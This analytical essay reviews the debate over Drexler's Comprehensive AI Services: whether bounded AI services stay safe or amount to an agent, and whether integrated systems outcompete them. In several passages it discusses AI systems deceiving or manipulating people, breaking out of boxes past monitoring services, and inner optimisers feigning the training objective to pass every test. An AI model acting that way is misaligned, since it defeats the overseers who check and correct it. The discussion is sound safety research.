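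Drexler makes a similar point in his report. A system violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions only if its choices are incompatible with every possible utility function, so a system that never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally cannot violate them. The conditions constrain a system more when it repeatedly chooses among the same few outcomes, since it might then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but many services never face such choices. Shah therefore corrected Ngo's remark that AI services are not rational agents. He said they could well be rational, and that their bounded utility functions distinguished them.

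Shah suspected that people who talk about utility maximisers mean systems with long-term goals, but he did not know how to make that precise. He still thought "AGI agent" was slightly crisper than "service". That seems fair, since Dai had a clear picture of the extreme case, but the theorem behind it doesn't show where the extreme begins.

Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and elsewhere that there is none between agents and non-agents. He proposed studying the conditions under which AI becomes dangerous, so that developers would know more designs to be safe at any given standard of safety. Developers can build a safe system without knowing exactly where danger begins, but they need some idea of how far they are from it, and Ngo doubted that current AI was much of a guide to more powerful systems.

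### Plan makers and the cure for cancer

Planning is the hardest case because a small output can have enormous effects. A commenter mentioned Google Maps, which people usually think of as a tool even though it searches for a route and plans around obstacles. It can only avoid obstacles on its map, whereas a strategic planner would need a far richer model of the world, including how people would react.

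Dai assumed that long-term strategic planners would be available as services, and asked Shah to imagine requesting a plan to cure cancer. The planner returns its answer on time and within its computing budget, satisfying Shah's definition. Dai thought nothing in those limits would stop the plan from causing human extinction or including steps to deceive anyone who might interfere. A user who read the plan could reject it, but Dai worried that someone might skip this review and connect the planner directly to a system that carried out its plans.

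Shah conceded that dangerous subgoals could appear in the plan even if the planner had none of its own. He described them as "one level up" and felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. Possible reasons were that people could ask for a plan that interpreted their request pragmatically instead of literally, and that problems would be easier to find in a written plan than inside an opaque agent.

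Drexler's report contains a more exact argument about advice, although it covers only part of Dai's worry. Suppose an adviser offers plan a. Let p(a) be the probability that the client follows it, and V(a) the expected value of the result if the client does. If we ignore what happens when the client refuses, an adviser trained to produce good results will maximise p(a) × V(a). It can raise its score by exaggerating the benefits, because that makes the client more likely to agree. Drexler's solution is to train the adviser to maximise V(a) alone. V(a) doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the plan, so manipulating the client doesn't raise the adviser's score.

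This removes the motive for deceiving the client, but a bad V is still a problem. If V counts only cancer cases, a plan that causes human extinction scores very well. Drexler acknowledged that avoiding such plans depends on the quality of the options and their assessment. He expected predictive models of human approval to help, along with competing AI systems that would criticise each proposal.

McCluskey thought Dai's example misrepresented Drexler. He found "plan maker" ambiguous because it was unclear whether such a system had a bounded goal in Drexler's sense, and he thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to be safe. In his account, people would break the work into narrower goals with a lot of help from AI. They would then check that each goal was compatible with human welfare and reject any that were too hard to evaluate, which would cause some delay. Without those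 checks, a system might misjudge what people would accept as a cure and offer cryonic suspension or an uploaded mind.

McCluskey revised this after rereading the section on strategy. He now thought that senior decision makers would have a planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to it. Shah kept his own definition, which counted plan makers as services, and said that all his claims about services applied to plan makers too. He had tried to use words as Drexler did, but was not sure he had succeeded.

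Drexler's report supports Shah's view on plan makers. In one section Drexler argues that superintelligent systems can safely provide design and planning services, and in another he expects AI to suggest excellent strategic options. He also thought that a task needed limits but that the reasoning used to carry it out did not. In emails that Shah posted, he wrote that flexible computation in pursuit of a bounded task was simply useful, "regardless of planning horizon".

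On cancer, the report is closer to McCluskey. Drexler took the example from a paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replied that curing cancer involves many tasks: developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money, reviewing rival proposals and treating patients. He found it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all. But he expected AI to automate managerial tasks, including dividing up the work, as well as technical ones. People would oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and ethics already require it.

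Preventing Dai's disaster therefore depends more on the decisions of whoever uses the planner than on the definition of a service. McCluskey concluded that CAIS would probably depend quite heavily, in some cases, on human judgment about which tasks to give a service. He expected machine learning researchers to find a safe way of using it, but he did not think it was close to "an idiot-proof framework".

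## Whether a collection of services would act like an agent

Limits on each service do not settle what happens when thousands of services work together. Between them they can do anything an AGI agent could do, so the collection might turn out to be such an agent in all but name. Shah gave this worry its own heading in his LessWrong summary, "Isn't this just as dangerous as AGI?", and the answer he drew from Drexler rests on four premises:

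- A service with a bounded task has no reason to make long-term plans.
- Strong optimisation for a task narrows a system's behaviour.
- A system made up of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent.
- Services communicate through defined channels, which people can inspect.

Readers found something to object to in each of them.

### Goals that end with the task

Drexler based the claim about planning on two theses from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goals might be. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources. Drexler noticed that Bostrom had tied these subgoals to final goals that concern the future. By the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent system could just as well have a goal like the translator's, which gives it no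 reason to pursue those subgoals.

Drexler accepted that a world full of services would, as a whole, show the same tendencies. Security services protect software from tampering, AI research produces more capable systems, and services that provide value attract resources. He called these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and said that entities in the world economy already pursue all of Bostrom's subgoals. He thought that crediting the whole system with a will would be like crediting an ecosystem with one. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the collection must be an agent, but it is less reassuring about what the collection might do, since economies have done a lot of damage without a will.

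None of this removed Shah's reservation about systems that learn or plan while in use, but Drexler gave reasons to expect developers to avoid systems that learn in use. N self-driving cars that pool their experience gather a given amount in 1/N of the time one car would take, and the developer can test the improved software before releasing it. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. Computers also have distinct physical memory, so developers can separate what a system needs for one job from what it accumulates over many.

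These are reasons to keep learning out of finished products, but they don't make a system that learns in use any safer. In his report, Drexler described how a money-maximising learner on the internet, like the one in his 2018 talk, might bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He had argued that developers can control AI at several levels because the developer, the training system and the trained agent are distinct, but he admitted that these levels "can be collapsed".

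### Whether escape plans are easy to find

Drexler extended his point about the translator, that efficient training sharpens a system's focus, to services in general. He compared them to vehicles, noting that a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He wrote that well-optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises the system for its resource use and side effects. Drexler considered these natural conditions for services. In emails that Shah posted, he added that many people habitually treated flexible optimisation as the problem, when it typically constrains a system strongly.

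Shah wrote that a system considering something like breaking out of its box would usually find no workable plan, and that training would favour thinking that helped with the task. Donald Hobson, a LessWrong commenter, disagreed, writing that the box is full of holes, that breaking out is easy, and that nobody knows how to tell what counts as a hole.

Shah replied that, in the version of CAIS he found most compelling, a system becomes competent at something only through experience. It would have to try breaking out a few times before getting good at it. The first attempts would not help with its task, so training would discourage them long before the system could succeed.

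Hobson thought that a system so easily stuck would be neither very intelligent nor very useful. He noted that people can realise a good plan ought to exist, work it out, and succeed on the first try. He also cited AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which would play perfect chess as soon as someone told it the rules. He granted that the reinforcement learning of the time mostly followed small local improvements and so rarely broke out of anything, although a few systems had come close by exploiting glitches. He did not want to rely on that limitation.

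Shah agreed about AIXI but said that nobody knew how to build anything close to it. He then changed his argument. In a world of services, he wrote, the system would probably find the escape plan, but another service, meant to prevent things people would not want, would block it.

Shah concedes a good deal to Hobson in the later argument. Shah had earlier argued that the dangerous plan never becomes workable, but now accepts that it does and argues that other services catch it, so safety depends on how well services check one another. The earlier argument is also weakest for systems that plan while in use, because planning can let a system get things right without practice. Shah had accused Drexler of neglecting such systems.

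### Two services with no common preference

Drexler complained that informal discussions of AI safety usually treat a group of rational AI agents as one larger agent. He called the case for doing so extraordinarily weak, because there is no standard way to combine different agents' preferences.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a company has two services that choose how to send its parcels. One always picks the fastest option and the other the cheapest.

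| Option | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | £30 |
| Van | 2 | £40 |
| Ship | 5 | £10 |

The company pays for flights from a special budget, so the cost service decides whenever a plane is one of the two options. The speed service decides between van and ship. The company therefore chooses a plane over a van because it is cheaper, a van over a ship because it is faster, and a ship over a plane because it is cheaper.

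Each service is consistent, but the company prefers plane to van, van to ship, and ship to plane. No utility function U over the three options can describe these preferences, because it would need U(plane) > U(van) > U(ship) > U(plane), which would make U(plane) greater than itself. One could still invent a function over complete histories that fits the company's behaviour, as one could for a rock's, but it would not help predict what the company will do next.

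The example proves that rational parts can make an incoherent whole, but not that the whole will stay incoherent. Someone could charge the company a small fee each time to swap its ship for a van, the van for a plane, and the plane for a ship, so that it paid three fees and ended up where it started. Its managers would probably notice and change the rule, which would make the company look more like a single agent. Even if its preferences stayed incoherent, the company could still do harm.

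Drexler also pointed out that interacting rational agents may not reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each consider only the effects of their own choice will betray each other, although both would do better if both cooperated. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of McCluskey's Bayesian Investor review asked whether this still held for agents that use functional decision theory. Such an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running, so two identical copies would cooperate. Advanced AI systems that reasoned this way might coordinate much better than Drexler's game theory suggests.

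Drexler argued that many services would be fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adjust to another agent's purposes, and that collusion gets harder as systems become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge, abilities and roles. He considered some conflict useful, as when one service proposes an action and another criticises it. An outsider can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

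Drexler claimed only that a collection of services need not act as an agent. He counted accidental agents among the risks of CAIS because evolution had produced powerful agents out of lesser systems. He expected perverse interactions between services to be routine and thought researchers would learn from them, whereas people would lack this experience if an AGI appeared suddenly. He wanted designers to study how to make systems stable and transparent while other researchers studied what unintended agents might be like. Shah likewise thought existing work on AI safety could apply if the system of services began to behave like an agent.

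### Overseers and company heads

Ngo thought a collection of services would be much more like an agent than Drexler claimed, even if it arrived in the form Drexler described. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* he gave two reasons, one about how services work together and the other about competition.

Someone or something has to choose the services for each new task and combine their work. Ngo thought that this would require a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning, and enough time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Developers might train an overseer service for this role. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. The limits on those services would then offer little protection, because for most complex tasks some combination of them would work. The Comprehensive AI Services model itself relies on combinations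 of services being able to do anything.

Shah replied that a service could have broad understanding, as translation shows. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said the point of CAIS was that services would not have such goals. If an overseer did develop them, he said, people could still monitor which services it used for each task and limit the information it received. He admitted that an overseer working against its supervisors would still be dangerous. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. They agreed that the disagreement was then about whether developers could split up such work and still compete.

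Ngo's argument from competition starts with a chief executive who takes advice from one AI and has another carry out the decisions. Once the executive can no longer improve on either AI, the company has no reason to keep an executive. The separate AIs then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

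Drexler nevertheless doubted that competition would force leaders out of decision-making. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but provides for an immediate counterstrike.

Shah compared the human role to how he used Google Maps. He almost always followed its directions, but checked that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, so human checks need not slow a company much, and companies led by people could keep up with those run entirely by AI. He weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped to cure cancer, solve climate change and end global poverty.

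Ngo considered this kind of human involvement irrelevant. The AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a board of directors watches a chief executive. He thought chief executives were the closest people come to being maximisers. They have clear measures of success, can expand into new countries or influence politics, and have to deal with unexpected problems such as a hurricane hitting a factory. An AI that did the job well might care about moral limits, or public opinion might only be restraining it temporarily, and nobody would know which.

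By this stage Shah had lost sight of the claim originally in dispute. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but pointed out that people have significant control over human ones. He also saw a marked difference between such a system and a literal maximiser of some long-term goal. Ngo has the stronger argument about day-to-day control. A driver can see that a road is closed, but someone checking a strategy better than any they could devise may not recognise a comparable fault in it, so Shah's comparison works best for plans whose faults are easy to see.

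### Inspecting the channels

Much of Shah's confidence rested on people being able to see the requests that services send one another. Drexler accepted that the inner workings of neural networks were opaque and might remain so, but he thought developers could control what went in and out. A system can use only information that it receives in training or in use, or that it can infer from those inputs, and inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics alone. A service also cannot pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code it uses to communicate.

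Developers could also give a service an outside tool during training, so that it would not need to develop the same ability internally and they could see when it used the tool. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. Its use of services for preparing and delivering food would be unremarkable, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

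The commenter jvmncs doubted that services would stay so separate. Suppose a keyboard's correction service, a translator and several text classifiers all use one language model. It would make sense for each to send information about its errors back to the model, which would then improve for all of them. Developers would be training part of the collection as one system. The commenter conjectured that a network of services trained this way would be equivalent to some utility-maximising agent. They saw a range between Drexler's separate modules and a fully integrated system.

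Shah broadly agreed. He thought the main problem in this example would be opacity, because the services' shared language would become more specialised and harder for people to read. Drexler had written that components could be distinct and yet deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. If a channel carries only such representations, people can still see which components are communicating, but they may no longer be able to tell what the communication is about.

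### A plan maker, a plan executor and the internet

Drexler had argued that an AGI agent was more complex than a set of services because its builders had to integrate all its abilities into a single autonomous, self-modifying agent. Wei Dai asked why this should be hard, since someone could deliberately connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet so that it could call on other services as needed.

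Shah thought that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent. As he understood the term, developers would optimise such an agent as a whole, until it directed all its intelligence at one long-term goal about the history of the universe. Dai's system differs in several ways:

| | AGI agent, as Shah understood Drexler | Dai's combination |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The whole system together | Each part separately |
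| Goal | One fixed long-term goal | Whatever the user asks the planner for |
| Plans | Hidden inside the system | Available for people to read |
| Correcting a bad goal | The agent resists | The user can change the request |
| Checking against human approval | Needs a second AGI agent, which may manipulate people | A separate model can check the plan |

The entry about manipulation comes from Shah's reasoning that a model of human approval good enough to supervise an AGI agent would itself have to be an AGI agent, with a goal such as predicting approval as accurately as possible. It might then influence people to make their approval easier to predict.

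Shah conceded that his distinction "does not clearly solve any major problem". It is useful because a careful user could add checks, whereas Dai had in mind somebody who wanted an AGI as quickly as possible and had removed them. If that person asked for a plan to gain as much power as possible, the combined services would pursue a long-term goal for as long as they ran. Drexler had also written that people could combine services to produce complex agent behaviour, up to and including that of a unitary AGI.

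McCluskey tried to think of dangerous combinations of ordinary services and could not find any. A self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous together to him. But he admitted that he had looked for only a few minutes and wanted something more convincing. His list also leaves out the strategic planner, the part that makes Dai's combination worrying.

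### Inner optimisers

Shah would still have worried about inner optimisers even if developers gave every service a bounded task and nobody combined the services recklessly. An inner optimiser is a trained system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. Training produces this objective, which may differ from the one developers chose to train on. Shah said in his thread that he did not know what Drexler thought about this.

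Five months later Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed the problem at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called such systems mesa-optimisers, and Drexler was among the people they thanked for comments on drafts. In one of their examples, an agent is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and training cannot distinguish the two. The two goals would lead it to act differently in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

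This weakens the premise about bounded tasks, which concerns the objective developers use in training. After training, an inner optimiser's behaviour depends on its own objective, which may not have the same limits. The distinction also counts against jvmncs's conjecture that training a network of services together would make it an agent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap is optimised to keep water in but does not itself optimise for anything.

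They cite Drexler's report partly as a possible remedy. They expected inner optimisers to be more likely when a system has to cope with many different situations, and suggested that building many restricted services might make them rarer while remaining competitive. Their simple model supposes that training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. There are N situations, each needing different behaviour. Producing a system that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest of the training is spread across the situations. Training then favours the x that maximises

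(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 100 and f(x) is 10x, so that x can be at most 10. With five situations, a system that does no searching gets 100/5 = 20 bits for each, while one that searches as much as possible gets only 10. With fifty situations, the system that does no searching gets 2 bits for each and the other still gets 10. Broader training therefore shifts the advantage from fixed rules to internal search. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They offered no experiments because they expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

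Other parts of Hubinger and colleagues' analysis are less favourable to Drexler, although they did not apply them to his proposals. He wanted to penalise both the computation that a service uses and its model's capacity. They thought that penalising running time would discourage inner optimisers, but that pressure for simple or compact systems would encourage them, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Drexler also relied on models that predict human approval. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tasks that involve modelling people were more likely to produce inner optimisers, because reasoning about people involves reasoning about optimisation.

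They identified two places in CAIS where an inner optimiser could arise. One is the service that does the final job, as in any other machine learning system. The other is a service in the middle of the chain that develops the services below it, and it would pursue its own learned objective while building them. They described people as involved throughout the chain, with many opportunities to intervene. But they also warned that a capable inner optimiser might learn to behave as though it shared the training objective in order to pursue its own later, and a service that did this could pass the tests at every stage.

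## Whether integrated systems would outperform services

If a single system trained as a whole does the same work better than separate services, companies will probably choose it and lose the boundaries and checks that Drexler wanted to keep for safety. Readers raised this objection more than any other. Shah based his version on the recent history of machine learning, and Ngo on the nature of difficult tasks.

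### Shah's case from deep learning

Shah thought the lesson of deep learning was that if developers can train a system end to end, it will work better than one whose structure they designed. He wrote that this had already happened in computer vision and natural language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. Early vision systems, for example, used hand-written programs to pick out edges and textures, and trained only the final step that named the object. In the early 2010s, networks that learned all the steps together overtook them.

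In the comments under his summary, Shah stated more exactly that, for any particular task, an opaque, integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services if it has enough computing power, data and model capacity. He meant only performance at that task. He agreed with Drexler that the collection of services would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which would make it more robust and better at transferring skills.

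People look like a counterexample, since they handle large jobs in a very structured way. Shah guessed that this was because a brain has a fixed size and a person gets only so much experience, so on big tasks people never reach the point where an unstructured approach would work better.

About two years later, Shah described how the balance between integrated and structured systems would shift over time. Let R be the combined level of data, model capacity and computing power, and R\* the level at which an integrated system overtakes a structured one on a given task. Shah expected R\* to be higher for harder tasks. The numbers below are invented.

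| Task | R\* | Better approach when R = 50 | Better approach when R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10 | Integrated | Integrated |
| Driving a car | 200 | Structured | Integrated |
| Developing a drug | 5,000 | Structured | Structured |

As R grows, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people find more complex tasks that only structured systems can manage. Shah expected this to continue until AI was a little beyond human level, and wrote "after that who knows what happens".

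This version gives services a lasting role, because they would do the most complex work at any given time. But it also means that today's structured systems are weak evidence of how developers will do the same jobs later.

Two commenters cited the writer Gwern, who had argued that AI agents would outcompete AI tools. As Shah remembered the argument, agents win because they can optimise things that tools cannot, including their own thinking. Shah did not think this was decisive against Drexler, since separate research services would keep improving the other services. But he agreed with Gwern's conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

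### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo summed up his objections by saying that it is harder to ensure each service is safe when the services are more powerful, but harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent when they are less powerful.

Drexler responded to the worry about powerful services with his translation example, where a system has vast knowledge but a narrow job. Ngo's more original arguments were about combining services, and he used the writing of his own post as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how CAIS would divide the work of understanding a high-level idea among several services, or how a service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote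 the essay.

Ngo thought an AGI might well contain modules, but that it would be very uncompetitive to require people to specify what each one does, or even to understand it. Learned representations already outperformed hand-made ones on the relatively simple tasks of 2019 because, he argued, "we aren't smart enough to understand" the best ways of organising thought.

Ngo also thought that different tasks would need the same abilities. People use most of the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do, so if many services needed similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient. A merged system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because developers would not have to keep retraining it. He thought such a system would be the sort of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service.

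This last step isn't justified, because a system can learn fast and have broad abilities without wanting anything beyond its current task. In his later *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah pointed out that systems in CAIS could be able to learn across many domains, but each would specialise for efficiency, much as he had learned AI research and not plumbing.

Ngo had two more general reasons for expecting unified agents. People are the only known example of general intelligence, and they are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah preferred to look at how earlier technologies had developed. Ngo replied that no earlier technology had resembled either a unified AGI or a distributed system capable of every human task. Shah said only that he disagreed, and called the dispute "a case of reference class tennis", meaning that each could keep choosing the comparison that suited him. He did give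 the human example some weight.

Ngo's other reason was that people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers would favour designs of that kind. Shah found this weak, because the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely. Ngo offered to withdraw the point if most AI researchers took AGI from supervised learning (learning from examples) as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. Shah thought researchers had good reasons not to, mainly that supervised learning would be limited to human performance. Within a few years, the most general AI systems were language models that learned mainly by predicting text, which by Ngo's own test makes his point about bias much weaker.

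### Drexler's opaque box

Drexler answered these objections partly in his report and partly by email. In the report he argued that AGI agents only look simpler than services, because describing a system as a single agent hides the work it has to do without reducing it. An agent that improves itself without limit has to do everything that automated AI research does. An agent that can perform any task needs the equivalent of a comprehensive range of services, plus a way to coordinate them.

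It follows that anyone who assumes an unexplained breakthrough for the agent must allow the same breakthrough for services. Drexler added that a complete set of services can do any task by definition, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example by doubting that it is feasible. A complete set would also include a service that coordinated the others, so a user would not notice that they were separate.

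The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats "AGI" as an explanation of how a machine could do everything, but Shah's objection was about performance. Two systems can do the same things and still differ greatly in quality and cost, so an argument about what systems can do doesn't show which will be better.

Drexler's claim that an agent would be harder to build depends on how much of the integration people have to do themselves. With language models, training did most of the integration. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that such models showed how one system could have broad abilities, and that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument.

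In his 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that training one system on everything made sense. He added in the report that researchers were having trouble transferring skills even between similar video games, so he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks.

He thought that separate components would often be better even for a single task. A self-driving car that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would do better to use a model of human behaviour that had learned from many settings. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might struggle to discover the mathematics it needed, and could get help from a system that specialises in mathematics.

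Drexler's driving example supports training on varied data more clearly than it supports separate systems, because a single large network could learn from both roads and playgrounds. The example favours services only if learning about children in a separate component is also more reliable or takes fewer resources.

Drexler thought that critics often made the mistake of starting with a hypothetical system that can do everything and asking how to divide it up, which makes division look difficult and inefficient. In practice, developers start with parts, such as vision and planning, and combine them to do broader jobs. This partly answers Ngo's question about how to split up the writing of an essay, because nobody needs to start with a complete essay writer. But developers would still have to find parts that could write the essay when combined.

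In emails Shah posted, Drexler listed ways separate services could work closely together. They could exchange internal representations that people cannot read. Developers could train them jointly for jobs they often did together, and the system could automatically match each new task to suitable services. He argued that whatever integrates the abilities inside an agent could presumably integrate services too.

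He also expected few direct links between distant skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. He thought this followed from the tasks themselves, not from the limits of human minds. Shah thought it came from those limits, but admitted that he did not know how to argue for his view.

A commenter called lemonhope suggested training two networks on different tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, with connections between their internal layers. If the game player's processing helped with the translation, training should strengthen those connections. Nobody in the thread reported trying this. Even a clear result would only cover the chosen pair of tasks, and Drexler expected services to share widely useful abilities and never claimed that all tasks were unrelated.

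### Separating integration from goals

The emails led Shah to split the dispute into two questions. His earlier phrase "monolithic AGI agents" had combined how a system is built with how it behaves. He now asked first whether AI systems would be modular and transparent or opaque and well integrated, and second whether opaque, integrated systems would have the long-term goals behind the classic worries about AGI.

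The answers can combine in four ways:

| | No long-term goal | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Drexler's services | Dai's planner and executor, with a user who asks for power |
| Integrated | A single network that translates text | The classic AGI agent |

Drexler thought broad abilities would come from sets of focused systems, while Shah thought integrated systems would gradually replace them. Shah was not sure how much they disagreed about how broadly the systems would plan. He found it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, though he still worried about inner optimisers.

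This concedes a lot to Drexler. If Shah was right about both questions, integrated systems might outcompete services without producing the AGI agent that people feared. But much of Drexler's safety case would fail, because few channels between services would be left to inspect.

Shah suspected that the classic risks came from the ability to enter a new domain and quickly perform well in it, which people have but machine learning at the time lacked. He thought this was a different form of optimisation from the narrow, task-focused kind used in training, and he did not understand it well. Ngo had also singled out fast learning as the ability that fitted CAIS least.

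### Joint training and Hanson's lumps

The commenter jvmncs, who had suggested that services could pass their errors back to a shared language model, asked why the choice between modules and integration had to be all or nothing. This joint training works directly when each step is differentiable, meaning that developers can calculate how a small change in a component affects the result. For other steps, such as choosing one option at random, jvmncs suggested a stochastic computation graph, which describes the whole network in a way that still lets developers estimate which changes would help.

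Developers could then train some groups of services together and leave others separate. The method would be hard to apply to services that create new services, because the network would change as it ran. Shah said he had rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy, and Drexler had already allowed for joint training in his emails. All three could accept a mixed system, so they disagreed about how much of the system developers would merge.

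The economist Robin Hanson had long argued that a single AI system was unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world, because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. In *How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019), published on 14 February, he asked how lumpy tasks are, where a lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split among several services.

Hanson thought that Drexler's critics agreed with him that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than the services' insides. He took the real disagreement to be about whether efficiency would produce integrated systems large enough to be dangerous if they had the wrong values. He compared the idea that it would to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything.

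Economists study firm size partly by asking when a company makes something itself and when it buys it. A carmaker might design its own engines but buy its tyres. Companies tend to make things that need close coordination with their central decisions or that are hard to specify in a contract. When neither applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Because of these effects, Hanson wrote, most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

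He expected the same of software. Machine learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but the best ones still had a lot, and he thought much larger systems would need more. He accused people who worried about AI of ignoring the history of business and software. He added that anyone afraid of very large AI firms should first remove the policies that favour large technology firms, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them, and regulations with fixed compliance costs.

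Hanson's comparison is useful because it predicts where integration will happen, but the prediction does not always favour Drexler. Ngo's essay, for example, needs close coordination and is hard to specify in advance, so by Hanson's reasoning one service should do all of it. The comparison also has a weakness, since even the smallest firm is made up of people, each of whom is a general intelligence. Economics can explain why people divide work among themselves, but not whether it would be efficient to build a worker out of narrower parts.

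McCluskey wondered whether people underestimate CAIS, as they do markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. He gave the idea little weight, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not seem especially prone to underestimating markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to rely so heavily on how well two particular people resisted bias.

Shah's review notes the common criticism that integrated systems would eventually outperform services. It then cites a post comparing this criticism to old fears that firms under capitalism would grow too large, which, according to the post, did not happen. The post is almost certainly Hanson's. The review deliberately omits authors' names, but Hanson made exactly this comparison and directed it at the same critics. Shah does not say whether the argument changed his mind.

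### McCluskey's two tests

In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey was less sure than either side. He was somewhat inclined to favour unified agents when he compared driven businessmen such as Bill Gates with bureaucracies such as the post office, but he worried that the comparison was misleading for machines. He knew that modularity usually makes software easier to develop, but it seemed less important in machine learning, where a typical system relearns a lot that it could have delegated. On the other hand, he cited Google researchers who had found that machine learning code was only a small part of most real-world machine learning systems.

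McCluskey therefore proposed two things to watch, the first being self-driving cars. He expected a car's main driving software to contain more than ten independently trained machine learning modules if Drexler was generally right, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong about modularity. He searched briefly for the answer in 2019, did not find it, and asked whether anyone else could.

The second was his fire alarm, the point at which developers have to give systems broad goals to compete. He thought reaching that point would also show that something was wrong with the CAIS model. He could not think of a realistic case in which delays from human checks would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent.

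A commenter suggested high-speed share trading as an example, since programs there already pursued profit faster than people could supervise them. Regulators had said such trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, although others credited the programs with the quick recovery. Trading shows that competition can remove human supervision, but it is less clear that competition requires broad goals, since a program that trades one portfolio has a fairly narrow goal.

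### Self-driving software since 2019

Car companies have moved towards integration. In 2024 Tesla began widely releasing driving software in which neural networks trained end to end replaced most of the hand-written code for driving decisions. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said in 2025 that a single network turns camera images and other signals into driving controls, and that training adjusts all of it together. This design would put Tesla well below McCluskey's threshold.

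In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo described a mixed design. Its components pass learned representations to one another, and errors can travel back through the whole system during training, much as jvmncs had proposed. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can use to check it. McCluskey's count does not fit this design well because the components are distinct but not independently trained.

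A year earlier, Waymo researchers had built an experimental driving model on top of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Training it to plan the car's path, detect objects and map the road all at once improved its performance on each task, which supports Ngo's argument about shared faculties. Drexler had also thought it implausible that the best approach would be to train one system both to converse and to drive, but this model at least started from a system that could converse. The researchers noted, however, that it needed a lot of computing power to run, could handle only a few images at a time and did not use laser or radar sensors.

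The evidence counts against modularity within a task but is much less relevant to modularity between tasks, which mattered more to Drexler's forecast. A single network that drives a car still provides a bounded service. Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in 2025 as a separate system from the driving software.

### General models as agents and teams

General-purpose models are a harder case for Drexler. According to *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the economics of AI, the leading companies' largest language models are the best systems for virtually all AI tasks, and few specialised models remain. Developers train these models on the whole internet and can add new workflows and business knowledge through further training or in the prompt. The title works as an answer to Hanson because the two halves of a brain cooperate without contracts or prices.

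The essay's "virtually all" is broad, but the general pattern is hard to dispute, and it differs from the one Drexler described in 2019. In 2023 he acknowledged this, writing that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services but now thought general abilities made it easier to create systems for focused roles. On this view, a service is a job given to a general model, and the same model can translate a letter for one customer and write code for another.

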